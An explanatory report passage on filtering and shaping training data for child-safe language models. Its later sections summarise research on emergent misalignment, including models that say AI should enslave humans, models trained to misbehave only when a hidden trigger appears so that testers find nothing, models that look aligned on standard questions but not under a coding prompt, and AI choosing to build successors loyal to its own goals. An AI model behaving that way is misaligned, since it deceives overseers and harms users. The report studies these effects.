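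Outsiders can't tell from these descriptions whether a company has kept a hazardous subject out of its training data. A model's refusal to discuss the subject doesn't prove that the data excluded it, since a model that knows the subject well can also refuse.

### Finding everything that should go

Running a filter takes fairly little compute, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiment showed, but getting reliable examples of what the filter should remove is much harder. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls the shortage of high-quality labels the critical challenge for this approach. O'Brien and colleagues could rely on papers that experts had already sorted, but Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for testing their classifiers and had to generate them.

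When Rathi and Radford changed some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A builder can compensate by removing more doubtful text, with the loss of precision described earlier. In their experiments, this kept out more medicine but made the models worse at everything else. Rathi and Radford expect larger models to cope better because these can learn the permitted subjects from the text that remains.

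Some researchers try to avoid needing complete labels by keeping the hazardous text and controlling where the model stores what it learns. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes one such method, GRAM, which the company developed with the research firm AE Studio. The model has a small extra set of neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the model in the usual way, but text about virology, for example, can change only the virology module. The developer can later delete that module and leave the others in place.

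One experiment used children's stories labeled by topic. Deleting the module for a topic left a model that performed almost exactly like one trained without those stories. A larger experiment on web text, code and scientific papers used four modules that could each be turned on or off, so a single training run produced 16 versions of the model. With data filtering, a developer would have to train each version separately. GRAM matched data filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and it was about as resistant to attempts to retrain the missing subject.

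*Beyond Data Filtering* explains that methods of this kind may also tolerate missing labels, because once a module has begun to specialize in a subject, unlabeled text about that subject tends to train the same module. One of these methods worked even when the labels covered only half of the harmful examples. An ordinary filter would have left the other half in the corpus for the whole model to learn from.

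GRAM is still experimental. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model, and the researchers measured only how well their models predicted text, not how well they performed practical tasks. It also wouldn't suit some builders, such as a parent who wants a children's model that never trained on adult material. The model would have trained on that material, and the parent would have to trust the developer to delete the right module.

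### Skills that return through neighboring subjects

Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. A researcher developing a vaccine needs to understand viruses, and so does someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. Perfect labels wouldn't solve this problem, because the same paragraph may help both people. Developers can offer a filtered model to the public and a fuller one to vetted users. Rathi and Radford suggest making the fuller version by training the filtered model on the removed text, which would take much less compute than training another model from scratch.

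A model might also infer the missing material from subjects its builders kept. A classifier selects documents or tokens about medicine for removal, but text about chemistry or statistics may also help a model solve medical problems. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filter removes text containing medical knowledge, which isn't exactly the text that improves medical ability. Their exam results suggest that small models couldn't make up for the loss, though a larger model with better general reasoning might get further.

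This could happen in computer security, because the skills needed to break into a program overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair one. Anthropic didn't optimize Claude Sonnet 5 for security work, so it judges that any security skill the model has probably comes from its general abilities. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also deliberately withheld security training from Claude Opus 5, but the model still did better on security tests than earlier versions. It found flaws in software 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5, a model with much stronger overall security skills. It was much worse at turning those flaws into working attacks, succeeding in 4 challenges to Mythos 5's 13.

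This isn't a direct test of data filtering, because withholding special training is different from removing every document about security from pretraining, which Anthropic didn't claim to have done. But a filter that removed only documents about attacks would still leave a lot of ordinary programming to learn from. Removing the programming too would probably lower the risk, but the model then couldn't write software. Anthropic concedes that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor removable modules can separate them.

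The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities and promising for open-weight models, but notes that it is expensive, makes errors and can damage a dataset. It adds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. A builder can remove virology by finding the documents that discuss viruses, but there is no comparable set of documents to remove to keep a model from agreeing with a child who says that seven times eight is fifty-four.

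## Does clean data make a model behave well?

A model can produce insults, flattery and bad advice without specialized knowledge, so a builder can't prevent them by leaving a subject out of the training data. The same reply can also be safe or dangerous depending on the situation, as when a child asks whether some berries are edible and "Yes, you can eat those" is helpful for blackberries but dangerous for deadly nightshade.

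Even a well-behaved model has the vocabulary to produce unwanted text, but it gives that text a low probability. Training on clean data might keep that probability low. Researchers have tested this mostly on toxicity, their usual term for rude, hateful or threatening language.

### Early toxicity filters and their costs

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus whose makers had already removed pages containing "bad" words. The researchers scored every remaining document with Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic. They trained one model on all of C4 and three on versions without the documents above a chosen score. Each model then continued 100,000 openings taken from web pages, 25 times each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations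 was toxic, again according to Perspective API:

| Training text | Share of C4 kept | After harmless openings | After toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores above 0.2 removed | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores above 0.1 removed | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores above 0.05 removed | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| All of C4, with an output filter | 100% | 5% | 31% |
| Scores above 0.05 removed, with an output filter | 22% | 1% | 8% |

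Stricter filtering of the training text led to less toxic output, but even the model trained on the cleanest 22 percent of C4 often wrote something toxic when the opening was toxic. Another method filtered the output with a separate classifier. The program wrote up to four versions of each continuation and kept the first one that the classifier rated as harmless, or the least toxic if none passed. This worked better than the strictest training filter and didn't discard any of the corpus, though using both filters worked best.

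Human raters and Perspective API both rated the filtered models as less toxic on average. But after strong filtering, most of the continuations that the tool scored as very likely to be toxic seemed harmless to the raters. Among the strictest model's continuations with a toxicity score above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay".

The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text, to about the level of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. The model's loss rose by 7 percent on the least toxic documents and by 34 percent on the most toxic ones. A classifier that used the model's internal activations also became slightly worse at recognizing toxic text. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.73. This matters for a children's model, which should detect when a child repeats something cruel a classmate said.

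Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering increased the loss more on the sentences about women. It also increased the loss more on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in the English typical of white Americans. Even before filtering, the model was worse at predicting African-American English, which makes up only 0.07 percent of C4's documents.

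In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern without filtering any pretraining data. They tried fine-tuning GPT-2 on harmless comments, steering it in two ways as it generated text, and filtering its output. All four methods reduced toxicity. They measured the side effects with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which rises when text is harder to predict. One of the steering methods roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans, but multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". When people compared the models' continuations, the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often if the opening was in African-American English.

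Xu and colleagues trace this to the examples that toxicity classifiers learn from. People who don't know African-American English often label harmless sentences in it as toxic. Many truly toxic comments also attack minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the names of these groups with abuse. Xu and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Cleaning a children's corpus with such a classifier could remove a picture book about a girl with two mothers.

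Like BookCorpus, the books in the Pile, a large mixed corpus, include unsuitable content. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared the Pile's sources and found that its books were the most readable documents and also the most toxic. Most were not children's books, but the result shows that well-written text isn't necessarily gentle. The researchers also trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. Removing toxic documents made the models write less toxic text but weakened their performance on other tasks. When low-quality documents were removed instead, the models performed better but became more toxic.

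### Adding hateful text on purpose

These early experiments mostly measured models before post-training, but a model that writes more toxic text after pretraining might still be easier to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by mixing C4 with posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content.

The researchers trained models of one billion parameters, keeping the amount of C4 text the same and raising the share of 4chan posts from zero to 25 percent in five-point steps. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful language. Another was steering, which changes a model's activations as it writes. They identified 30 small parts of each model whose activations best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and pushed those activations toward the harmless side. They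 also tried preference training and fine-tuning on example conversations.

The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts about minority groups, as scored by Perspective API:

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
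| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After every kind of correction it was less toxic, though fine-tuning made only a small difference. Steering worked best with about 10 percent of 4chan text and became less effective beyond that. The researchers warn that other developers would have to find the right share for their own models.

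Their explanation is that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure this overlap, which they call entanglement, as follows:

entanglement of concept i = the largest |v(i) · v(j)| for any other concept j

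Here v(i) is a vector of length one in the direction that represents concept i. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. If the vectors for toxicity and anger are 30 degrees apart, their dot product is 0.87, so steering a model away from toxicity pushes it almost as far away from anger, and it may no longer be able to write about an angry giant. If they are 80 degrees apart, the dot product is only 0.17, and the model can still write about the angry giant.

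The researchers first tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Patterns with few training examples were more entangled, and adding examples reduced the overlap. In the larger models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the activations about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when 25 percent of the training text came from 4chan.

However, strong steering harmed the 4chan-trained model's ability to predict ordinary text considerably more than the clean model's. Weak steering did little harm, and on the prompts in the table, the 4chan-trained model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering. The reverse was true on another set of prompts. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to get harmful replies. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded in 46 percent of cases on the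 clean model and 38.5 percent on the 4chan-trained model, a difference of 15 cases out of 200 that could be due to chance.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, looked for a way to teach a model about harm without simply giving it hateful posts to imitate. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, starting from educational web pages and other text. Classifiers rated documents from 0 for safe to 5 for the most harmful, and the researchers then treated the text in different ways:

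- Documents with scores from 1 to 3 went to a language model, which rewrote them with an explanation of the risks or the historical background. For example, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a mother explains the picture to her child.
- Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other person politely declines, giving a reason.
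- A language model also turned these conversations into articles explaining why the behavior is wrong, which the researchers call moral education.
- In a further version, the training program scattered a special warning tag through harmful passages. When the finished model wrote a reply, a search program looked ahead and dropped the half of the possible continuations after which the tag was most likely.

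All the models went through post-training that included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, nearly all of them refused such requests almost every time. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful, and tested them again:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All of the original text | 38.8% |
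| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

Training only on safe text produced the least robust model. Maini and colleagues suggest that because the model wasn't trained on harmful material, it didn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point gap between the first two rows may partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs, but it isn't evidence that filtering alone helped. Filtering barely reduced general ability. The filtered model averaged 42.7 percent on nine standard tests, compared with 42.8 percent for the model trained on everything.

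The mathematics training is a realistic hazard for a children's product, because a company might teach its model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tune it on arithmetic to help with homework and not think to repeat the safety tests. When Maini and colleagues introduced the warning tags only during post-training, the model answered about 30 percent of harmful requests after the mathematics training, almost four times as many as when the tags were in the pretraining text.

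The results of Maini and colleagues and of Li and colleagues conflict less than one might expect from their methods. In both experiments, a model trained only on clean text was harder to keep well behaved later than one that had also learned something about harm. But Li and colleagues measured how offensive a model's writing was, while Maini and colleagues counted how often a model went along with harmful requests. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by politely helping someone commit fraud.

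The two studies point to different choices about raw hateful text. The 4chan-trained model behaved better than the clean model only while a steering program corrected it, and behaved worse without correction. That is a serious drawback for a model that parents can download and run without the steering program. Rewritten text had no comparable drawback in Maini and colleagues' tests. Even before post-training, their safety-trained model answered 11 percent of harmful requests, compared with 44 percent for the standard one. Neither team compared raw 4chan posts with rewritten ones, so the experiments can't show which would help the same model more.

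Children's books already resemble the rewritten text in some ways. In many stories about bullying, a character says something cruel, another is hurt, and an adult explains why it was wrong. Deleting every story that contains an insult would also remove those explanations. However, both studies used web text, so it remains to be tested whether such stories would have the same effect in a bounded model.

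### Pretraining on text about AI

Most children's books contain little about how a computer program should treat its user. Web pages discuss this a lot, and many describe machines that lie or seize power. If a developer tells a model trained on web pages that it is an AI assistant, the model might imitate those machines.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One used unfiltered text. For another, the researchers used lists of words and phrases to remove documents about AI and negative descriptions of other nonhuman intelligent beings. This removed about 9 percent of the pretraining text. The other two models used unfiltered text plus generated documents about AI, which made up roughly 1 percent of the total. In one set of generated documents, AI systems faced a difficult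 choice and behaved as their developers intended, while in the other set they behaved badly.

Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one, an AI system has to design its successor and can make the new system loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The researchers call the second choice misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developers intend. They generated documents about situations similar to those in the first group of questions, but not for the second group:

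| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text improved the model's choices here, but adding good examples helped much more. The examples also improved its choices in situations they didn't describe, so the model hadn't just memorized the right answers. Tice and colleagues note that many of the added examples show an AI system considering the harmful option before rejecting it. The model trained on filtered text had seen very little about such choices.

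A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45 percent isn't strong evidence of a harmful tendency. The questions also test only which of two written options a model picks, and the model may act differently in a long conversation.

The effect persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, versus 34 percent for the unfiltered model. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as with the 4chan posts, early exposure may have made the bad behavior easier to correct. But when they added the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training.

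Developers may be able to use this method without training a model from scratch, because adding good examples during the last 1 percent of pretraining achieved most of the benefit. This slightly reduced general ability, with average scores on seven standard tests falling by two to four percentage points.

A builder could add similar documents to a closed corpus, such as stories in which a talking robot gently corrects a child's sums. The corpus would still be closed, but it would no longer consist only of books written for children, because part of it would be there to teach the model how to behave.

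### A general model fine-tuned on children's stories

Few companies train a model from scratch, because it is much cheaper to fine-tune a general model on a small set of suitable examples. Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026) did this with three 8-billion-parameter models in *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*.

The researchers wanted stories for children learning to read, from kindergarten to second grade. They started from a course of 129 lessons, each for practicing particular speech sounds. Two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, had already written ten stories each for every lesson, a total of 2,580. The researchers tried four ways of fine-tuning the smaller models on these stories. For example, one used only the better stories, and another gave more weight to stories that scored well on measures such as readability and low toxicity.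 After fine-tuning, each model wrote ten new stories per lesson, or 1,290 for each method.

The fine-tuning changed what the models wrote. The better methods produced stories that were easier to read than GPT-4o's. The stories also repeated elements of the models' examples, often featuring Sam, Pam, pigs and mats on farms. Average toxicity, as measured by Detoxify, was close to zero.

Shen and colleagues still found insults or unpleasant remarks, including "you're too fat" and "this smells too stinky", in at most five stories from each set of 1,290. One flagged line, "the pig can gag", seems to come from the lessons themselves, since a model asked to practice a few sounds has few words to choose from.

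Five in 1,290 is about 0.4 percent. If 25 children in a class each read a new story on 180 school days, they would read 4,500 stories, and at that rate about 17 would contain something of this kind. The true number could be higher, because Shen and colleagues looked closely at the stories that Detoxify had scored unusually high, and the program misses much of what might frighten or upset a child. No teachers or parents rated the stories, and Shen and colleagues advise against letting children use the models without adult supervision.

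The insults could have come from the original pretraining, the stories used in fine-tuning, or a new combination of ordinary words, and the study doesn't establish which. It does show that a general model fine-tuned on thousands of suitable examples can write like a children's author almost all the time and still produce an occasional insult.

### Insecure code and bad behavior

The reading-story models kept a little unwanted behavior after narrow training. In other research, narrow training created unwanted behavior that the original model hadn't shown. Betley and colleagues first reported this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A later version appeared in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

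The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Such a flaw might let a stranger read a website's customer records by typing a command into the search box. None of the examples discussed violence, politics or the place of AI in society.

Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, reports that the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80 percent of the time. The fine-tuned version also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with none for the original. It might say that AI should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. The researchers had selected the questions, so the 20 percent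 figure doesn't mean that one in five everyday replies would be harmful.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that, in a control experiment, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, so programming examples alone weren't responsible. In another control, the assistant in the training examples still wrote insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples behaved well on other questions. The harm therefore depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

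The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. These models gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so someone who tested them without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

A toxicity filter wouldn't have caught the training examples, since they contain no insults or threats. A programmer could have spotted the flaws by reading the code, but would have had little reason to expect the finished model to recommend violence. In subliminal learning, described earlier, a reader may find nothing wrong with the training text.

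### Does the effect go beyond code?

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes similar experiments with wrong advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, the researchers had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these subjects made the model broadly misaligned, more so than fine-tuning on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

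This matters for a model that teaches children, because a company could easily fine-tune it by accident on thousands of homework conversations in which many of the answers are wrong. The experiments used training sets made up entirely of wrong answers, though, so they don't show that a few mistakes among good answers would have the same effect.

Insecure code does not affect every model the same way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and measured the change on six tests. Deception rose most, by 23 percentage points. But the paper cites researchers who found no effect in Qwen3-32B. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), insecure code reduced alignment in a much larger Qwen3 model, as well as in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. Differences in size or fine-tuning method could explain the conflicting Qwen3 results.

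### Why would bad code lead to bad advice?

Nature Asia reported in January 2026 that it was still unclear how the behavior spreads from one task to another. One explanation is that the model imitates characters from its pretraining text, which include both kind and malicious ones. An assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code behaves like a malicious character, so fine-tuning on such examples may make malicious replies more likely across all tasks. This explanation fits the security-class control, in which the assistant gave insecure code to a student who had asked for it.

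Another explanation is that narrow fine-tuning weakens the good behavior added in post-training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an earlier finding that a misaligned model's activations become more like those of the model before post-training. In its own experiments, models with better initial alignment deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60. The researchers warn that these models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. A model that starts out well behaved also has more room to get worse.

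In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes for the training prompts overlapped substantially with those for unrelated test questions, which suggests that the fine-tuning altered something both had in common. Activations from before the fine-tuning also helped predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. The researchers then varied the training process, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well without giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but they found no clear case.

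If fine-tuning brings out malicious characters from the pretraining text, a corpus without such characters would leave less to bring out. Children's books wouldn't meet that condition, because many have villains such as wolves and wicked stepmothers. If fine-tuning instead weakens the effects of post-training, a bounded model would fall back on the behavior it learned from its corpus. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text didn't protect their models from emergent misalignment, so good examples in the corpus may not be enough in either case.

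Mixing good examples into the fine-tuning data can also make a model seem safer than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that combined insecure code with examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. DeepSeek-V3.1 then looked well behaved on the standard questions, however much insecure code the mixture contained. But when a system prompt about coding came before the same questions, the model gave misaligned answers, and it did so more often as the share of insecure code increased. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern. A company that fine-tunes a storytelling model on homework conversations should therefore test how it behaves when helping with homework as well as when telling stories.

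## Why has the line between small and large models blurred?

A company making a children's product will often fine-tune a small general model, because small models are cheap and can run on a phone or inside a toy. It may also assume that a small model can't have learned much that is unsuitable for children. This was a reasonable assumption when GPT-2 struggled to finish a paragraph, but it is a poor one today, partly because "small" can refer to several different quantities.

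### What "small" can mean

The usual measure of a model's size is its total number of parameters, which determines how much memory it needs. Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so developers also report the number of active parameters. A model can also be small in the number of tokens it trained on, the compute used to train it, or the cost of running it.

A simple rule connects these quantities:

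training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and the other four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A finished model only makes predictions, so running it takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, uses the six-operation rule in its notes. It estimates 1.2 × 10^25 operations for GLM-4, a Chinese model with a speculated 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens.

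LittleLearner, the model limited to elementary-school material, has 5 billion parameters. Its corpus holds 88 billion tokens, but Li and colleagues set a training target of 80 billion, which gives:

6 × (5 × 10^9) × (80 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^21 operations

The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family has only 0.6 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), however, Alibaba trained every model in the family on about 36 trillion tokens:

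6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) = 1.3 × 10^23 operations

Training the smallest Qwen3 model took 54 times as much compute as training LittleLearner, though the Qwen3 model has only about an eighth of the parameters. Li and colleagues trained LittleLearner in 100 hours on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. At the same speed, training the Qwen3 model on those chips would have taken about 225 days.

The table adds the largest Qwen3 model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time:

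| | LittleLearner | Smallest Qwen3 | Largest Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 5 billion | 0.6 billion | 235 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5 billion | 0.6 billion | 22 billion |
| Training tokens | 80 billion | 36 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Training compute (operations) | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Operations per token when running | 10 billion | 1.2 billion | 44 billion |

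Of the two small models, LittleLearner has more parameters and uses about eight times as much compute per token, but the smallest Qwen3 model was trained on 450 times as much text. These figures don't measure what the text was about, so we can't tell from them whether a model is bounded.

### Training small models on enormous amounts of text

The smallest Qwen3 model trained on far more text than would once have seemed sensible. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 models in 2022, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. DeepMind used the results to fit a formula for a model's loss:

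loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because language is never fully predictable. The fitted constants A, B, a and b determine how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as N and D grow. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can then choose the N and D that give the lowest loss, called the compute-optimal point. A common rule of thumb based on this work is about 20 training tokens per parameter.

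By that rule, the compute spent on the smallest Qwen3 model would have suited a model of about 33 billion parameters trained on 660 billion tokens. Alibaba instead used 60,000 tokens per parameter. The larger model would probably have been better, but it would need 55 times as much compute to generate each token, and a popular model may generate trillions of tokens. Extra text shrinks only the last term of the formula, while the term that depends on the number of parameters stays the same.

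You therefore can't tell from a small parameter count how much text a model trained on or how varied that text was. The builder of a bounded model can hardly train on as much text, since LittleLearner's corpus would have to be repeated about 400 times to reach 36 trillion tokens.

Even a small model could have room for a lot of hazardous material. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026), a preprint on how much models know, cites estimates that a model can store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest Qwen3 model could hold 1.2 billion bits. If a page of technical instructions took 8,000 bits to store, the model could hold 150,000 such pages. The 8,000 figure is an assumption, since the actual number depends on how much of the page is predictable. The model has space for almost any single page on the web, though not for the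 whole web.

### Learning from a larger model

Small models have also improved because developers use large ones to teach them. Ordinary pretraining rewards only the token that comes next in the corpus, such as "food" in the sentence about hungry Jack. In distillation, the student can instead learn from all the probabilities the teacher assigns, including those for "berries" and "trouble". The loss then becomes:

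loss = −[p(1) × log q(1) + p(2) × log q(2) + … + p(V) × log q(V)]

Here p(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, q(i) is the student's, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The student learns something about berries from a sentence that doesn't mention them.

Using a general model as a teacher creates a problem for a closed corpus. Suppose a builder trains a model only on the text of approved picture books but, to speed up learning, has it match a general model's probabilities for each next word. Every sentence in the books is suitable, but the teacher's probabilities reflect what it learned from the web. The builder could read all the books and still not find what the student learned from the teacher.

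Alibaba used distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, to post-train its smaller Qwen3 models. In part of this training, the student learned from answers the teacher had written. The rest was on-policy, meaning that the student wrote its own answers and used the teacher's probabilities to improve them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes distillation as significantly better than reinforcement learning in both results and efficiency. Alibaba also used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of pretraining text, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code.

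In distillation, the teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports experiments on distillation during pretraining, some of which paired a 0.5-billion-parameter student with teachers of 0.4 to 1.2 billion parameters. Weaker teachers still helped, and larger ones didn't always help more. In a longer run on 300 billion tokens, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a better student than one with 8 billion. Choosing a small teacher therefore doesn't guarantee that the student will learn little from it.

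A distilled model inherits behavior from its teacher's training corpus, which the distilled model's builder never saw, and from the teacher's post-training. TinyStories has a milder form of this weakness because general-purpose models wrote all its stories. Subliminal learning, described earlier, is the extreme case, in which a trait passes from teacher to student through text that seems unrelated to it.

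Shared mistakes may help outsiders detect this kind of inheritance. Bojie Li took obscure questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Models from different companies almost never did (the median was zero), while versions of the same underlying model did 30 to 55 percent of the time. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36 to 50 percent of its wrong answers with each of four models from other companies, which fits training on text written by several of them. The evidence is only suggestive, because many comparisons used a few dozen questions or fewer and outsiders can't check how the companies trained their models.

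### Large models that run like small ones

The largest Qwen3 model is a mixture of experts. In this design, parts of the network are divided into many blocks, called experts, and a small component selects a few for each token. The model has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight for each token. A word in a recipe may go through different experts from a word in a poem, so a long text can use far more of the parameters than any single token does.

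Developers like the mixture-of-experts design because it saves computation. Alibaba's mixture-of-experts models performed about as well as its ordinary, or dense, models that were trained on the same text and had five times as many active parameters. A device still has to store all the parameters, so a toy with little memory couldn't hold such a model even if its processor were fast enough.

Describing mixture-of-experts models by their active parameters makes them sound more limited than they are. Bojie Li found that, among these models, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in factual knowledge and active parameters for only 41 percent. A model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, therefore probably knows more than an ordinary model with 3 billion. The design doesn't affect which texts a model trains on. A bounded model could use it, but having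 only 3 billion active parameters is not evidence that a model is bounded.

### Longer reasoning when the model runs

Developers can also get better answers from a model of the same size by letting it write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode for this and a setting that limits how many tokens it can use.

Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) shows how much this can add. The company, which tests AI models independently, ran two small models on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests:

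| Model | Reasoning | Score | Tokens written during the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Off | 37 | 25 million |
| Qwen3.5 27B | On | 42 | 98 million |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 32 | 7.1 million |
| Gemma 4 31B | On | 39 | 39 million |

Another Qwen3.5 model, with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, also scored 37 but generated 100 million tokens with reasoning on. At two operations per active parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10^17 operations. The 27-billion-parameter model needed about 1.4 × 10^18 to reach the same score without reasoning. A model with fewer active parameters can therefore generate four times as many tokens with less than half the computation.

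The longer a model can reason, the harder it is to predict its abilities from its training text. A model that can take only one or two reasoning steps may fail to connect facts scattered across several documents, while one that can take fifty might succeed. If the training text were chemistry textbooks with the dangerous recipes removed, the second model might be able to work out those recipes from what remained.

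Reasoning can't recover facts that don't follow from what the model has learned, such as the year a particular museum opened. LittleLearner also gained little from repeated attempts at advanced mathematics. But separate attempts differ from one long chain of reasoning, and nobody has tested a bounded model trained to reason at length.

### Search and other tools

A search tool adds new text to the model's prompt, so a model trained on a closed corpus is no longer limited to that corpus. A small model doesn't need to have stored a fact if it can look it up. Bojie Li cites earlier research in which models could look up less popular facts that they failed to recall from memory. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed that filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using information it retrieves.

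Tools differ in how much outside text they give a model. A calculator makes a model better at arithmetic without adding any text. A search engine that covers the whole web can return anything on it, including pages written to manipulate the model. If a builder limited searches to a children's encyclopedia that somebody had checked, the system would remain closed, but the builder would have to describe the encyclopedia as part of the system's material, along with the training corpus.

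A claim that a product's outputs are bounded has to cover the whole product, including any tools the model can use. A toy company could truthfully advertise a model trained only on children's books and still give it a search tool that lets it read out news reports of murders.

### How capable are small models now?

In data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger R1 scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4 had scored 31 percent two years earlier with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, or about 220 times as many. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them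 for particular tests, so the true lag may be longer.

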